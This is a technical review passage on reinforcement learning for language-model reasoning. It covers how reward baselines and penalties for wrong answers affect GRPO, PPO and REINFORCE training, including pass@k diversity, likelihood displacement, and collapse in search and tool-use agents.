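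Chung and colleagues also tested baselines in a 10-by-10 grid of four rooms, with goals giving rewards of 0.3 and 0.6 near the start and a goal giving a reward of 1 in the farthest room. With the lowest baseline, the natural-gradient agent settled on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Agents with higher baselines got more reward and kept more entropy, but did not fully converge to the best policy. In one version with the ordinary gradient, the agent with the higher baseline again kept more entropy but got less reward. So more exploration is not always better, and the grid results do not show how penalties affect pass@k in language models.

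### When the constant matters

Many training methods subtract a baseline that moves with the rewards, so changing the rewards from {1, 0} to {0, −1} doesn't affect the update. A *fixed-reference advantage* instead compares each reward with a constant, as when a right answer gets +1, a wrong answer gets −1, and nothing further is subtracted.

| Baseline | Adding a constant to every reward | Doubling every reward |
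|---|---|---|
| None | Changes individual updates | Doubles the update |
| Fixed reference other than zero | Changes individual updates unless the reference moves too | Changes the balance between successes and failures unless the reference doubles too |
| Running average of past rewards | Cancels once the average has caught up | Doubles the update once the average has caught up |
| Value network, untrained | Changes individual updates | Roughly doubles the update if predictions start near zero |
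| Value network, trained | Cancels | Doubles the update |
| Group mean | Cancels | Doubles the update |
| Group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation | Cancels | Cancels |

The last row describes standard GRPO, where the earlier group of eight with two correct attempts has advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 under all three rewards. When each attempt is scored only as right or wrong, changing the score for failures from 0 to −1 changes practically nothing, and a group in which every attempt fails still produces no update.

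*Back to Basics* (2024) describes a simple running average, the mean of all rewards so far, as a strong baseline with no settings to tune. A baseline like this, shared by many questions, gives every attempt in an all-failed group a negative advantage if the model succeeds on other questions.

In PPO, the effect of adding a constant to the reward fades as the value network learns. According to *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a valid baseline for each token may depend on the text so far but not on the next token. A value network meets this condition even when its predictions are poor. If it starts by predicting 0 everywhere, a failure has an advantage of 0 under {1, 0} rewards and −1 under {0, −1} rewards. Once it has learned to predict the average reward on a question with a 10% success rate, it predicts 0.1 and −0.9 respectively, and a failure has an advantage of −0.1 in both cases. The constant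 can therefore affect early training, when the policy may already be moving in a direction that is hard to reverse.

Doubling every reward matters less than the table suggests if the optimiser is Adam, because Adam largely cancels a change in the size of the whole gradient. But it does matter if the objective subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually β times the *KL divergence* from that model. With this penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e^((a − c)/β). This factor depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so {1, 0} and {0, −1} still share a best policy, but {1, −1} has a different one.

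Suppose the reference model succeeds 10% of the time and β is 0.5, a large value chosen for illustration. The best policy then succeeds 45% of the time under {1, 0} and 86% of the time under {1, −1}. Doubling β would bring the second figure back to 45%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives a GRPO objective with the KL term outside the normalised advantage, so doubling the rewards does not change that term's relative weight.

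Whether a constant in the advantage cancels on average also depends on which model generated the attempts. *Stable Asynchrony* calls some mismatch between the model that generates attempts and the model being trained inevitable in practical systems. If the attempts come from an older policy μ and the trainer makes no correction, a constant d in the advantage adds d × E_μ[∇ log π] to the update, which is generally not zero. A positive d trains the current model to imitate μ's attempts, and a negative d pushes it away from them, whatever their quality.

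*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) finds this imitation effect in AsymRE, a method that shifts the group-mean baseline by a constant. The paper argues that the effect is useful because it keeps the model close to its data. Negative rewards risk pushing the model away from its data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) warns that REINFORCE with negative rewards is reliably well behaved only if the training data come from the current model or one close to it. Weighting each attempt by π/μ restores the cancellation in theory, but PPO and GRPO clip these weights.

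### Random rewards as a test of the algorithm

Random rewards can test how closely an algorithm follows the true gradient. If a coin toss decides whether each attempt earns 1 or 0, every policy has an expected reward of 0.5 and the true gradient is zero. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reported such a test in an online note, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with four algorithms. Performance stayed flat with RLOO, which subtracts the mean reward of the other attempts, and with REBEL, which fits changes in the policy to differences in reward between pairs of attempts. It changed considerably with PPO and GRPO. GRPO improved the model in one run and made it worse in another that differed only in its random seed.

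Opposite results from two seeds could come from large random movements as easily as from a consistent bias. The bandit experiment gives clearer evidence. When two arms had the same average reward, REINFORCE did not favour either arm, but GRPO drifted towards whichever arm the policy was more likely to choose at the start.

Clipping can produce such a drift. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops receiving upward pushes from a batch once it reaches 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. Clipping therefore removes some of the upward pushes on rare tokens but not those on common ones.

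Oertell and colleagues blame heuristics such as clipping or normalisation, but rewards set by fair coin tosses cannot reveal a bias that comes only from dividing by the group's standard deviation. With such rewards, each attempt's advantage is symmetric around zero, so its average effect before clipping is zero. Normalisation departs from the true gradient when the rewards carry information. Davis and Recht's analysis implies that it then gives some questions more weight than their effect on average accuracy justifies, although the expected direction on each question stays correct.

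*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) had already found that GRPO with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The paper attributes the gain from random rewards to clipping, which can strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. According to an online summary of the paper, the gain was no longer reliable without clipping, and results varied between seeds.

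Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They trained the same model on random rewards with and without clipping, and accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its contribution was at least 17 times smaller than that of the unclipped term. However, this calculation compares the typical sizes of the two contributions. The unclipped term averages to zero under random rewards, so even a small bias from clipping could accumulate over many steps.

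In their experiments, clipping did affect the spread of the policy, as entropy fell in the clipped runs and rose in the unclipped ones. They also prove, for a simplified update without clipping, that random rewards can change entropy even though their average gradient is zero. The effect is proportional to the square of the step size. With two possible answers, entropy falls on average if the more likely one has a probability below about 0.82 and rises if the probability is higher. We should therefore expect a flat curve under random rewards when steps are small, but larger steps can shift the policy through noise alone.

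Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models gain from random rewards because mislabelled attempts do less damage to them. But in their formula, the expected damage equals the entire signal that correct labels would have provided, whatever the model's success rate. This leaves an average signal of zero, so the formula may help explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why they improve.

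Another possible cause is *contamination*, the presence of test questions in a model's earlier training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to memorised answers that training makes easier to retrieve. Chen and colleagues object that a smaller Qwen model, possibly also contaminated, did not improve in the same way, while a distilled Llama model did. But they report signs of contamination in the Llama model's base model and teacher, so their comparison does not rule out contamination as the cause.

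If a model fails every attempt at a question and each failure receives a fixed penalty of −1, the true gradient for that question is zero, as it is with random rewards. Any change in the model's answers to that question must then come from noise, from parts of the algorithm such as clipping, or from training on other questions.

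## What penalising wrong answers does to a model's outputs

With rewards of {1, −1} and no baseline, half of the average update comes from correct attempts and half from wrong ones. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained language models on each half separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. Some runs updated the model only on correct attempts, each with an advantage of +1, and others only on wrong attempts, each with an advantage of −1. These are the rewards {1, 0} and {0, −1} from the previous section. They have the same average gradient but produced noticeably different models.

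### Successes alone and failures alone

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, with eight attempts per problem. They skipped the usual advantage normalisation, because subtracting the mean from identical rewards leaves zero. For comparison, they trained both models with PPO and GRPO.

They then sampled 256 attempts at each test problem from the 7B model. If c of n attempts are correct, their estimate of pass@k for that problem is

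1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. The table gives the results in per cent for the MATH test set and for two sets of competition problems, AIME 2025 and AMC23. Its last row belongs to a weighted method described below.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 8 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME, k = 1 | AIME, k = 256 | AMC, k = 1 | AMC, k = 256 |
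|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Successes weighted at 0.1 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

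Training on failures alone came within a point of GRPO at pass@1 on all three tests, although it never rewarded a correct attempt. Training on successes alone gave the best pass@1 on AIME 2025 and AMC23, but at k = 256 it was below the base model on every test. Zhu and colleagues write that it falls behind the base model for k > 8, but by their figures it does so earlier on two tests, at k = 4 on MATH and k = 8 on AMC23. On AIME 2025, it stays within a point of the base model from k = 8 to k = 128.

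The MATH results are the most reliable, because AIME 2025 and AMC23 are small. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the lead of 53.3 over 46.7 at k = 256 is a difference of two problems. AMC23 has 40, so the lead of 100.0 over 97.5 is a difference of one.

Qwen3-4B has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and a non-thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it in non-thinking mode to see whether training could bring out an ability the model already had. On MATH, the untrained model scores 94.5 at pass@1 in thinking mode. In non-thinking mode, it reached 94.0 after training on failures alone and 93.9 after training with GRPO. At pass@64, the scores were 98.0 and 98.2 respectively. Training on successes alone brought no improvement and considerably lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23.

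Entropy on held-out problems followed the same order in the 7B model. It stayed close to the base model's throughout training on failures alone, dropped quickly when training on successes alone, and declined to levels in between with PPO and GRPO. Only the PPO and GRPO runs included a small penalty for drifting from the base model, so that penalty cannot explain why the failures-only model's entropy stayed closest to the base model's.

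Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that pass@k depends only on the chance of a correct attempt, not on how that chance is spread over different solutions. A high pass@k alone therefore does not prove that a model's outputs are varied. In their tests on GSM8K, a GRPO-trained model's correct solutions had 15% less lexical diversity than the comparison model's, but neither model was consistently ahead at pass@8 or pass@32.

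### Where a penalty sends the probability

Zhu and colleagues explain their results one token at a time, using the softmax rule from the first section. Under that rule, a penalty raises the logit of each token that was not drawn, in proportion to its current probability. Suppose the model is about to answer the divisor question and has four candidate tokens. The table shows one update with a step size of 1, again far larger than in real training.

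| Next token | Before | "6" drawn, A = −1 | "24" drawn, A = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 24 (correct) | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 12 (wrong) | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| cat (nonsense) | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Entropy | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.01 |

After the penalty on "6", the probability of "24" rises by 42% of its former value, that of "12" by 28% and that of "cat" by 7%. The more likely alternatives therefore gain more than a proportional share. This helps if the model's second most likely answer is correct, but it can mainly raise the probability of another wrong answer, as in the earlier three-answer example.

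Rewarding a correct answer reduces variety more than penalising a wrong one, because a reward lowers the logit of every token except the sampled one, including tokens that would lead to other correct answers. If two equally good solutions have equal probabilities, rewarding one makes the model more likely to sample it again, so chance can determine which one the model keeps producing. Penalising a wrong attempt raises the probabilities of both equally.

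Penalties can also reduce entropy, as in the first section's example, where penalising an option with a probability of 0.1 narrowed the distribution. *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that penalising the model's most likely choice when it is wrong raises entropy, provided the update is small enough. Failures-only training should therefore preserve variety best when the model's frequent mistakes are also its most likely choices.

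Failed attempts also contain a great deal of ordinary language and correct reasoning. The factor (1 − π_j) protects some of it: if a token has a probability of 0.99, a penalty lowers its logit by only 0.01 times the step size. Zhu and colleagues regard this as a way of preserving basic knowledge, but it protects a confident mistake just as well. (Their formulas contain an extra factor, the drawn token's own probability, because they differentiate the probability and not its logarithm. In the actual training loss, division by the old probability cancels that factor at the first update on each batch.)

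The same rule explains why they describe penalties as refining a model's knowledge more than adding to it. A penalty on one token does almost nothing to raise a very improbable token, even one that would be useful. By contrast, an *entropy bonus*, an extra term that rewards a spread-out distribution, promotes improbable tokens too. In the example, the bonus would raise the logit of "cat" by 0.035 and that of "24" by 0.040, for a weight and step size of 1. The penalty on "6" raises them by 0.01 and 0.30. Rewards have a similar limit, since they act only on solutions that the model samples.

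Zhu and colleagues also expect failures-only training to stop by itself, because a model that no longer makes mistakes receives no more updates. In practice, training still became unstable, and performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps.

### Giving successes a tenth of the weight

To keep the variety without this decline, Zhu and colleagues added correct attempts back into training with a small weight. Their method, Weighted-REINFORCE, gives each correct attempt a reward of +0.1 and each wrong one −1. They report that long training runs did not deteriorate.

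On MATH, it tied with PPO for the best pass@1, at 76.6, and had the best or joint best result for every k up to 64. On AIME 2025, it was best or joint best at every k except 1, where training on successes alone scored a point higher. Its lead over GRPO at k = 1 was only 0.3 points on each of the three tests. On MATH, the lead peaked at 1.8 points between k = 8 and k = 32 and shrank to 1.2 at k = 256. On AIME 2025, the lead reached 6.7 points, or two problems, at k = 256. On AMC23, the two methods tied at k = 256.

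Using weights of 0.1 and −1 is equivalent to using rewards of 1 and 0 with a baseline of 10/11 (about 0.91) and multiplying every update by 1.1. Weighted-REINFORCE therefore has, in effect, the kind of high, non-committal baseline that Chung and colleagues studied in bandits.

### Longer search within an attempt

Negative gradients can also change how much a model tries within a single attempt. Setlur and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with a version that sets every negative advantage to zero and leaves the positive ones unchanged. They used two tasks: Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, and DMATH, a collection of mathematics problems.

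On Countdown, the model trained without negative gradients stopped increasing the length of its attempts and the number of times it checked its work, and its accuracy fell. Its entropy collapsed, and it tried fewer distinct equations during training. On DMATH, more of its outputs ended in endless repetition. When Setlur and colleagues doubled the token limit at test time, the model trained with negative gradients outperformed the other by a wider margin on the hardest DMATH problems.

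They attribute the longer attempts to the penalty's effect on the special token that ends a text. When the model stops at a wrong answer, the penalty also makes it less likely to stop there. Some of that probability goes to continuations such as "Wait", after which the model checks its answer and tries again. If each guess fails with probability q and the model can recognise a correct one, m independent guesses all fail with probability q^m. With q = 0.8, one guess fails 80% of the time, five all fail 33% of the time and ten all fail 11% of the time. On this account, rewarding successes mainly lowers q, while penalising wrong answers also raises m, the number of guesses.

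A small simulation followed this pattern. The simulated policy could stop or choose one of 100 ordinary actions, only one of which was correct. GRPO first increased the average attempt length from 15 to 45 steps, then shortened the attempts once the correct action had become likely. Without negative gradients, neither the length nor the reward improved.

The benefit of penalising wrong answers depends on whether the model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Negative gradients helped Llama-3.2-3B far less on multiplication of long numbers, where it checks its work poorly. A tight token limit can reverse the effect, because an attempt that runs out of tokens scores 0, so training penalises long reasoning. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments, training on hard problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens led to overly short solutions.

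The full training recipe raised Qwen3-1.7B's AIME 2025 score from 35.5 to 43.8 at pass@1 and from 65.2 to 67.2 at pass@32. But the recipe also increased the difficulty and the token limit in stages, so these gains do not measure the effect of negative gradients alone.

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) likewise found that training on successes alone shortens answers and reduces entropy, while training on failures alone lengthens answers and maintains entropy. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, it found that training on either kind alone harms reasoning.

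### When successes are nearly enough

Wrong attempts helped much less in other experiments. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with RAFT, a form of rejection sampling. RAFT++ adds PPO's clipping and its correction for attempts generated by a slightly older policy. The table gives average accuracy (%) on three mathematics tests, with 16 attempts per problem.

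| Method | Wrong attempts used | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | None | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | None | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE with {1, −1} | All | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | All except those in all-failed groups | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | All except those in all-failed groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 iterations. Its entropy then fell and GRPO overtook it, but by only 0.2 points on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama.

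REINFORCE did worse than RAFT++ on both models, even though it learned from every failure. Xiong and colleagues attribute this largely to all-failed groups, which they found can seriously harm performance. GRPO skips these groups. Their method, Reinforce-Rej, explicitly removes both all-failed and all-correct groups, and performed about as well as GRPO. This fits the previous section's calculation that a fixed penalty adds mostly noise when the correct answer is very rare.

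Zhu and colleagues also penalised all-failed groups by a fixed amount and got better results than Xiong and colleagues. The training questions and the number of attempts at each may explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues used MATH problems, many of which Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve, and sampled eight attempts per question. Xiong and colleagues used Numina-Math, which includes problems as hard as those in international olympiads, and sampled only four, so they probably had more all-failed groups.

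Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) directly compared learning from successes alone with learning from failures alone in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, a study of training with few examples or unreliable rewards. They replaced GRPO's group mean with a constant baseline of 0, so that only successes change the model, or 1, so that only failures do. On science questions, with 8 or 1,024 training examples, both versions reached about the same pass@1 as standard GRPO and learned at a similar pace.

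### A negative signal in supervised learning

Supervised learning normally means making given examples more likely, which leaves no obvious use for wrong ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, short for Negative-aware Fine-Tuning, found a way to use them. If the old policy succeeds on a question with probability p, it is a mixture of its correct and its wrong attempts:

π_old = p × π₊ + (1 − p) × π₋

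Here π₊ is the distribution of its correct attempts and π₋ that of its wrong ones. The model being trained, π_θ, is meant to approach π₊. Putting it in place of π₊ and solving for π₋ gives

π₋ = (π_old − p × π_θ) / (1 − p)

The method makes wrong attempts more likely under this implied π₋, which requires making them less likely under π_θ. At the first update on a batch, correct attempts have a weight of +1 and wrong ones −p/(1 − p). Multiplying both weights by √((1 − p)/p), which gives harder questions more weight, produces exactly GRPO's advantages. At p = 0.25 these are +1.73 and −0.58, as in the earlier group of eight. The two methods differ only in how they limit later updates on the same batch.

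With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NFT averaged 51.7% on six mathematics tests, compared with 48.3% for rejection sampling and 49.5% for GRPO. With Qwen2.5-32B, it reached 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for rejection sampling. Entropy rose with NFT and tended to fall with rejection sampling. Performance dropped when NFT penalised increases in the probability of wrong attempts too heavily.

Chen and colleagues suggest that negative data matter more in larger models. But their smaller model had specialised training in mathematics and the larger one did not, so size is not the only difference between them.

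They also attribute 80% of the best 32B model's improvement to successes and the remaining 20% to failures. This split depends on measuring the effect of successes first. In Zhu and colleagues' MATH results, the best pass@1 was 13.4 points above the base model's. Training on successes alone achieved 81% of that gain, and training on failures alone achieved 93%, so the two contributions overlap heavily and cannot be separate shares of the total.

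### How metric, domain and baseline could reconcile the results

Part of the disagreement comes from the metric. A model that always solves half the questions and never solves the others has a pass@1 of 50%, as does one that solves every question half the time. At k = 8, the first still scores 50% and the second scores 99.6%. Rahman and colleagues reported their baseline comparison at pass@1, and Xiong and colleagues used average accuracy, which is the same measure. Zhu and colleagues also found modest differences at pass@1, with all their trained 7B models scoring between 74.1 and 76.6 on MATH. Their largest differences appeared at high k, which the other two comparisons did not cover.

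More variety is not always an advantage, either. In Rahman and colleagues' wider study, Llama models kept more varied outputs than Qwen models but generalised worse, and many of the Llama models' correct answers came after reasoning that did not support them.

The domain matters because a penalty relies on the model's own ranking of the alternatives. Zhu and colleagues used two models from the Qwen family, which is strong in mathematics, and they recommend their weighted method for models with such prior knowledge. Rahman and colleagues used only science questions that the model had solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. This filter excluded the questions on which fixed penalties are most likely to add noise.

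Training on successes only also removes a different share of the update under each baseline. With {1, −1} rewards, it removes half of the average update on every question. Under GRPO, the share depends on the success rate p. In a large group, p × s̄₊ + (1 − p) × s̄₋ is close to zero, so GRPO's update, σ × (s̄₊ − s̄₋), is about σ × s̄₊ / (1 − p). Correct attempts contribute σ × s̄₊, a share of 1 − p, so removing failures removes a share of p. Setlur and colleagues' successes-only version of GRPO therefore removed about 10% of the average update on a question solved one time in ten, but 90% on a question solved nine times in ten. Some of its effect may come from giving easy questions less weight.

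Successes and failures have the same average gradient, so it remains unclear why they gave Zhu and colleagues such different models. Clipping is one possible explanation. They made several updates on each batch, so the bias towards common tokens described in the previous section could have affected the upward pushes from successes. Clipping stops downward pushes once a token has lost 20% of its probability, whether the token was rare or common. Rahman and colleagues used each batch for a single update, which largely avoids clipping, and saw little difference between training on successes and training on failures. Separating this explanation from the effects of metric and domain would require repeating Zhu and colleagues' mathematics experiment with one update per batch and measuring pass@k up to 256.

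## When penalties make correct answers less likely

Penalties often preserve variety, but they can also lower the probability of the correct answers in a group. In the three-answer example, penalising C did this by shifting probability to B. In language models, it can also happen because a right and a wrong attempt at the same question usually share much of their text and come from the same parameters, so an update that makes the wrong attempt less likely can do the same to the right one.

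*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model must work out how many primes below 30 are odd. The correct answer is 9. In one wrong attempt, the model lists all the primes correctly but stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so it leaves out 29 and answers 8. GRPO penalises the correct list of primes as heavily as the mistake.

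### When the correct attempts in a group lose probability

The group-standard-deviation identity shows when the penalties outweigh the rewards. For a small step, an attempt's log-probability changes by its gradient s times the parameter change, which is η × σ × (s̄₊ − s̄₋). Averaged over the correct attempts in the group, the change is

η × σ × (|s̄₊|² − s̄₊ · s̄₋)

Without the penalties, only |s̄₊|² would remain, and the correct attempts would always become more likely. The overlap s̄₊ · s̄₋ measures how strongly the correct and wrong attempts pull the parameters in the same direction. If it exceeds |s̄₊|², the correct attempts become less likely on average. The likelihood of the wrong attempts then falls even further, because the gap between the two always grows by η × σ × |s̄₊ − s̄₋|². The lost probability goes to attempts outside the group.

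Deng and colleagues measured this change. They sampled eight attempts per question, kept only the groups with both right and wrong attempts, and made a single GRPO update, resetting the model before each question. They tested a 0.5B Qwen model and a 1.5B Qwen mathematics model on MATH, and a 1.5B DeepSeek model on AIME problems. On many questions the correct attempts gained little probability, and with the DeepSeek model a significant share of them lost probability. They call both outcomes *lazy likelihood displacement*, so the term doesn't always mean a loss.

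Setting the negative advantages to zero made the gains much larger, several times as large on many of the worst-affected questions. But on some questions the mathematics model gained less without penalties than with them, which the formula allows when the overlap is negative. Training that model on successes alone also gave a lower average accuracy on five mathematics tests than GRPO did, 39.8% compared with 41.1%. Raising the probability of the sampled correct attempts as fast as possible therefore doesn't necessarily improve the model.

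### Which tokens do the damage

The overlap comes from individual pairs of tokens. A language model's last layer computes its logits from a *hidden state* h, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. If an update changes only this layer, training on token y′ at hidden state h′ changes the log-probability of token y at hidden state h by

η × A × (h · h′) × (e_y − π_h) · (e_y′ − π_h′)

Here e_y has a 1 for token y and 0 elsewhere, and π_h lists the model's probabilities at h. The difference e_y − π_h is the prediction error.

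Suppose a right and a wrong attempt have similar hidden states at a step where the model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5. If both attempts chose the same token, the inner product of their prediction errors is +0.5, and penalising the wrong attempt also makes the right one less likely. If they chose different tokens, the inner product is −0.5, and the penalty makes the right attempt more likely. If both chose a token with a probability of 0.99, the inner product is only 0.0002. The penalty therefore does harm mainly at shared steps where the model was unsure, and helps where the attempts diverge.

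The theorem in Deng and colleagues' paper adds up such terms over all pairs of tokens. A correct attempt gains less probability when wrong attempts pass through similar hidden states with similar prediction errors, and more when other correct attempts do so. The theorem assumes infinitely small training steps and hidden states that training can adjust freely, but the score it gives has some predictive value in real models. The score identified five of the ten questions with the smallest gains among 57 for the DeepSeek model, and six of the ten among 47 for the Qwen mathematics model. Random selection would find about two in each case.

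One remedy, Negative Token Hidden Reward (NTHR), scores each token in a wrong attempt by its total effect on the correct attempts in the group. It then reduces the penalty on tokens that score above a threshold, which it sets from the correct attempts' effects on one another. In the prime-number example, high-scoring tokens include "odd", "prime" and "intersection". In the one-update test, removing the penalty from these tokens consistently raised the gain of the correct attempts, while removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only modestly.

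The effect on accuracy is less certain. The table gives the averages over five tests, in per cent, and then the change on the three largest.

| Model and training set | GRPO | NTHR | Change, all five tests | Change, three largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 11.7 | 12.7 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 27.0 | 28.5 | +1.5 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 41.1 | 41.9 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
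| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaleR | 37.8 | 39.6 | +1.8 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 33.9 | 36.3 | +2.4 | −1.2 |

The two largest improvements come entirely from AIME 2024 and AMC, which have only 30 and 40 problems. The 3B model solved six more problems across these two benchmarks.

### Collapse in search agents

The same mechanism may be more dangerous when a model calls tools repeatedly within an attempt. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied Search-R1, a method that trains models to answer questions with a search engine. With GRPO, all four Qwen2.5 models (3 and 7 billion parameters) collapsed within 300 steps, and the reward dropped to zero.

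The paper describes three stages. At first, the reward rises but the likelihood of correct attempts hardly changes. In the run the paper examines most closely, the likelihood then declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120, while the reward kept rising and the gradients stayed at a normal size. After step 120, the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large, and the reward fell.

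The proposed explanation for the acceleration is a "death spiral" in which the model's prediction errors grow as attempts become less likely, so the next penalties have a stronger effect and lower the likelihood further. Repeating the one-update test at different points in training showed that correct attempts became less likely for more than half of the questions between steps 120 and 140. Entropy also rose sharply before the collapse. Longer attempts or more frequent searching cannot explain the change, because the length of the attempts and the share with valid searches stayed nearly constant.

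In search tasks, right and wrong attempts overlap heavily because many wrong attempts begin with a good query. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong attempts retrieved the same documents as the first search in a correct one. GRPO penalises that search along with the bad answer. The retrieved documents are also unlike the model's own writing, and the model assigns a lower likelihood to what it writes after them. It fell further with each additional round of search. PPO is more stable in this setting, possibly because its value network can give a good search and a bad answer different advantages.

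Deng and colleagues' regulariser, LLDS, adds a penalty to the loss when an update makes a correct attempt less likely. For each search or answer in the attempt, it compares the total log-probability before and after the update. If the total has fallen, the penalty is a weight λ times the average decrease over the tokens that became less likely. LLDS also applies to attempts with an advantage of zero. A 3B model collapsed around step 200 with λ = 0 and around step 220 with λ = 0.01, but remained stable through the 500 plotted steps with λ = 0.2.

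Average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets rose from 35.0% to 48.0% for the 7B base model and from 39.6% to 48.3% for its instruction-tuned version. For the 3B base model, it rose from 31.2% to 36.0%, and to 44.0% with a variant that protects the final answer less. The GRPO baselines come from the earlier Search-R1 paper, which used the best checkpoint before collapse and allowed one more search round, so the comparison does not show the effect of the regulariser alone. The regulariser's effect on stability is clearer, but that does not prove that displacement starts the collapse, because penalising falling probabilities also limits how far the policy can move, which might prevent a collapse with another cause.

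### Another explanation for the collapse

Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, attribute the collapse to *control tokens*, the special markers that open a tool call or end the model's turn. They trained two smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on 300 questions that require several function calls. The 1.5B model at first kept tool calls and ordinary text separate. Then fragments of tool markers appeared in its text replies, and eventually most of its outputs were only a marker opening a tool call followed by one ending the turn. The 1.7B model was less unstable.

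On this account, training makes certain markers too probable, so the model loses the format but keeps the underlying skill. As evidence, Hao and colleagues report that GRPO-trained models remained relatively stable when the test used a different format. Tool use may be especially sensitive to formatting errors. In *ResT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) find that structured, low-entropy tokens largely determine the reward in tool-use tasks.

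The two explanations are compatible in principle, since probability lost by correct attempts must shift to other outputs, which could include control tokens. But the collapses look different, because the search agents' entropy rose until they produced random tokens, while the 1.5B function-calling model converged on one short, useless output. Tracking both the likelihood of correct attempts and the probability of control tokens in the same run would show which changes first.

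Hao and colleagues found that supervised training on good examples before reinforcement learning stabilised the 1.5B model, though the 1.7B model still sometimes collapsed later. Alternating supervised training with reinforcement learning also improved stability, but performance got worse on unfamiliar formats and content.

### Penalties on old data have no floor

When attempts come from the current model, a penalty's expected effect shrinks as the penalized output becomes less likely, because the model produces that output less often. This does not happen when attempts come from an older model or a fixed dataset. Suppose a wrong answer makes up 30% of the old data, but the current model gives it a probability of 0.001. With fresh attempts, the expected change to its logit is about −0.001η. With the old data and no correction, the change is about −0.3η, or 300 times as large, and it stays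 near that value however unlikely the answer becomes.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* expresses this through the loss. Under rewards of {1, −1}, training on data from an old policy μ minimises

−Σ_correct μ(y) log π(y) + Σ_wrong μ(y) log π(y)

The first sum cannot fall below zero, but the second goes to minus infinity as the probability of any wrong attempt in the data goes to zero. The optimiser can therefore always reduce the loss by making such an attempt less likely. This makes the logits more and more negative and eventually damages the model's other outputs.

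The paper's remedy multiplies each penalty by π/μ, capped at 1. In the example, this ratio is 0.001/0.3, which brings the expected push back to about −0.001η. Rewards keep their full weight, because a correct attempt that has become unlikely should still receive a strong upward push.

The experiments used Llama 3 8B, trained on 16 stored solutions to each GSM8K training problem without a KL penalty. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its solutions lacked the required answer format. PPO did not collapse but soon stopped improving, because most of the data fell outside its clipping range. The tapered method kept improving and did substantially better than training on the correct solutions alone.

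Once the penalties taper, the model can benefit from many of them. Under {1, −1} rewards with a baseline c, a dataset in which a share p of the attempts is correct has an *effective* share of

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c)]

Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH was highest when correct attempts carried about 10–20% of the total weight. Zhu and colleagues' Weighted-REINFORCE weights failures ten times as heavily as successes, so correct attempts carry 9% of the weight when right and wrong attempts are equally common. However, they trained on fresh attempts.

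### Where the baseline should lie

Lowering the baseline is a simpler safeguard. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) train on old data using the advantage r − b, where r is the reward and b is the baseline, without correcting for the data's age. They prove that this training improves the policy when b is no higher than the expected reward.

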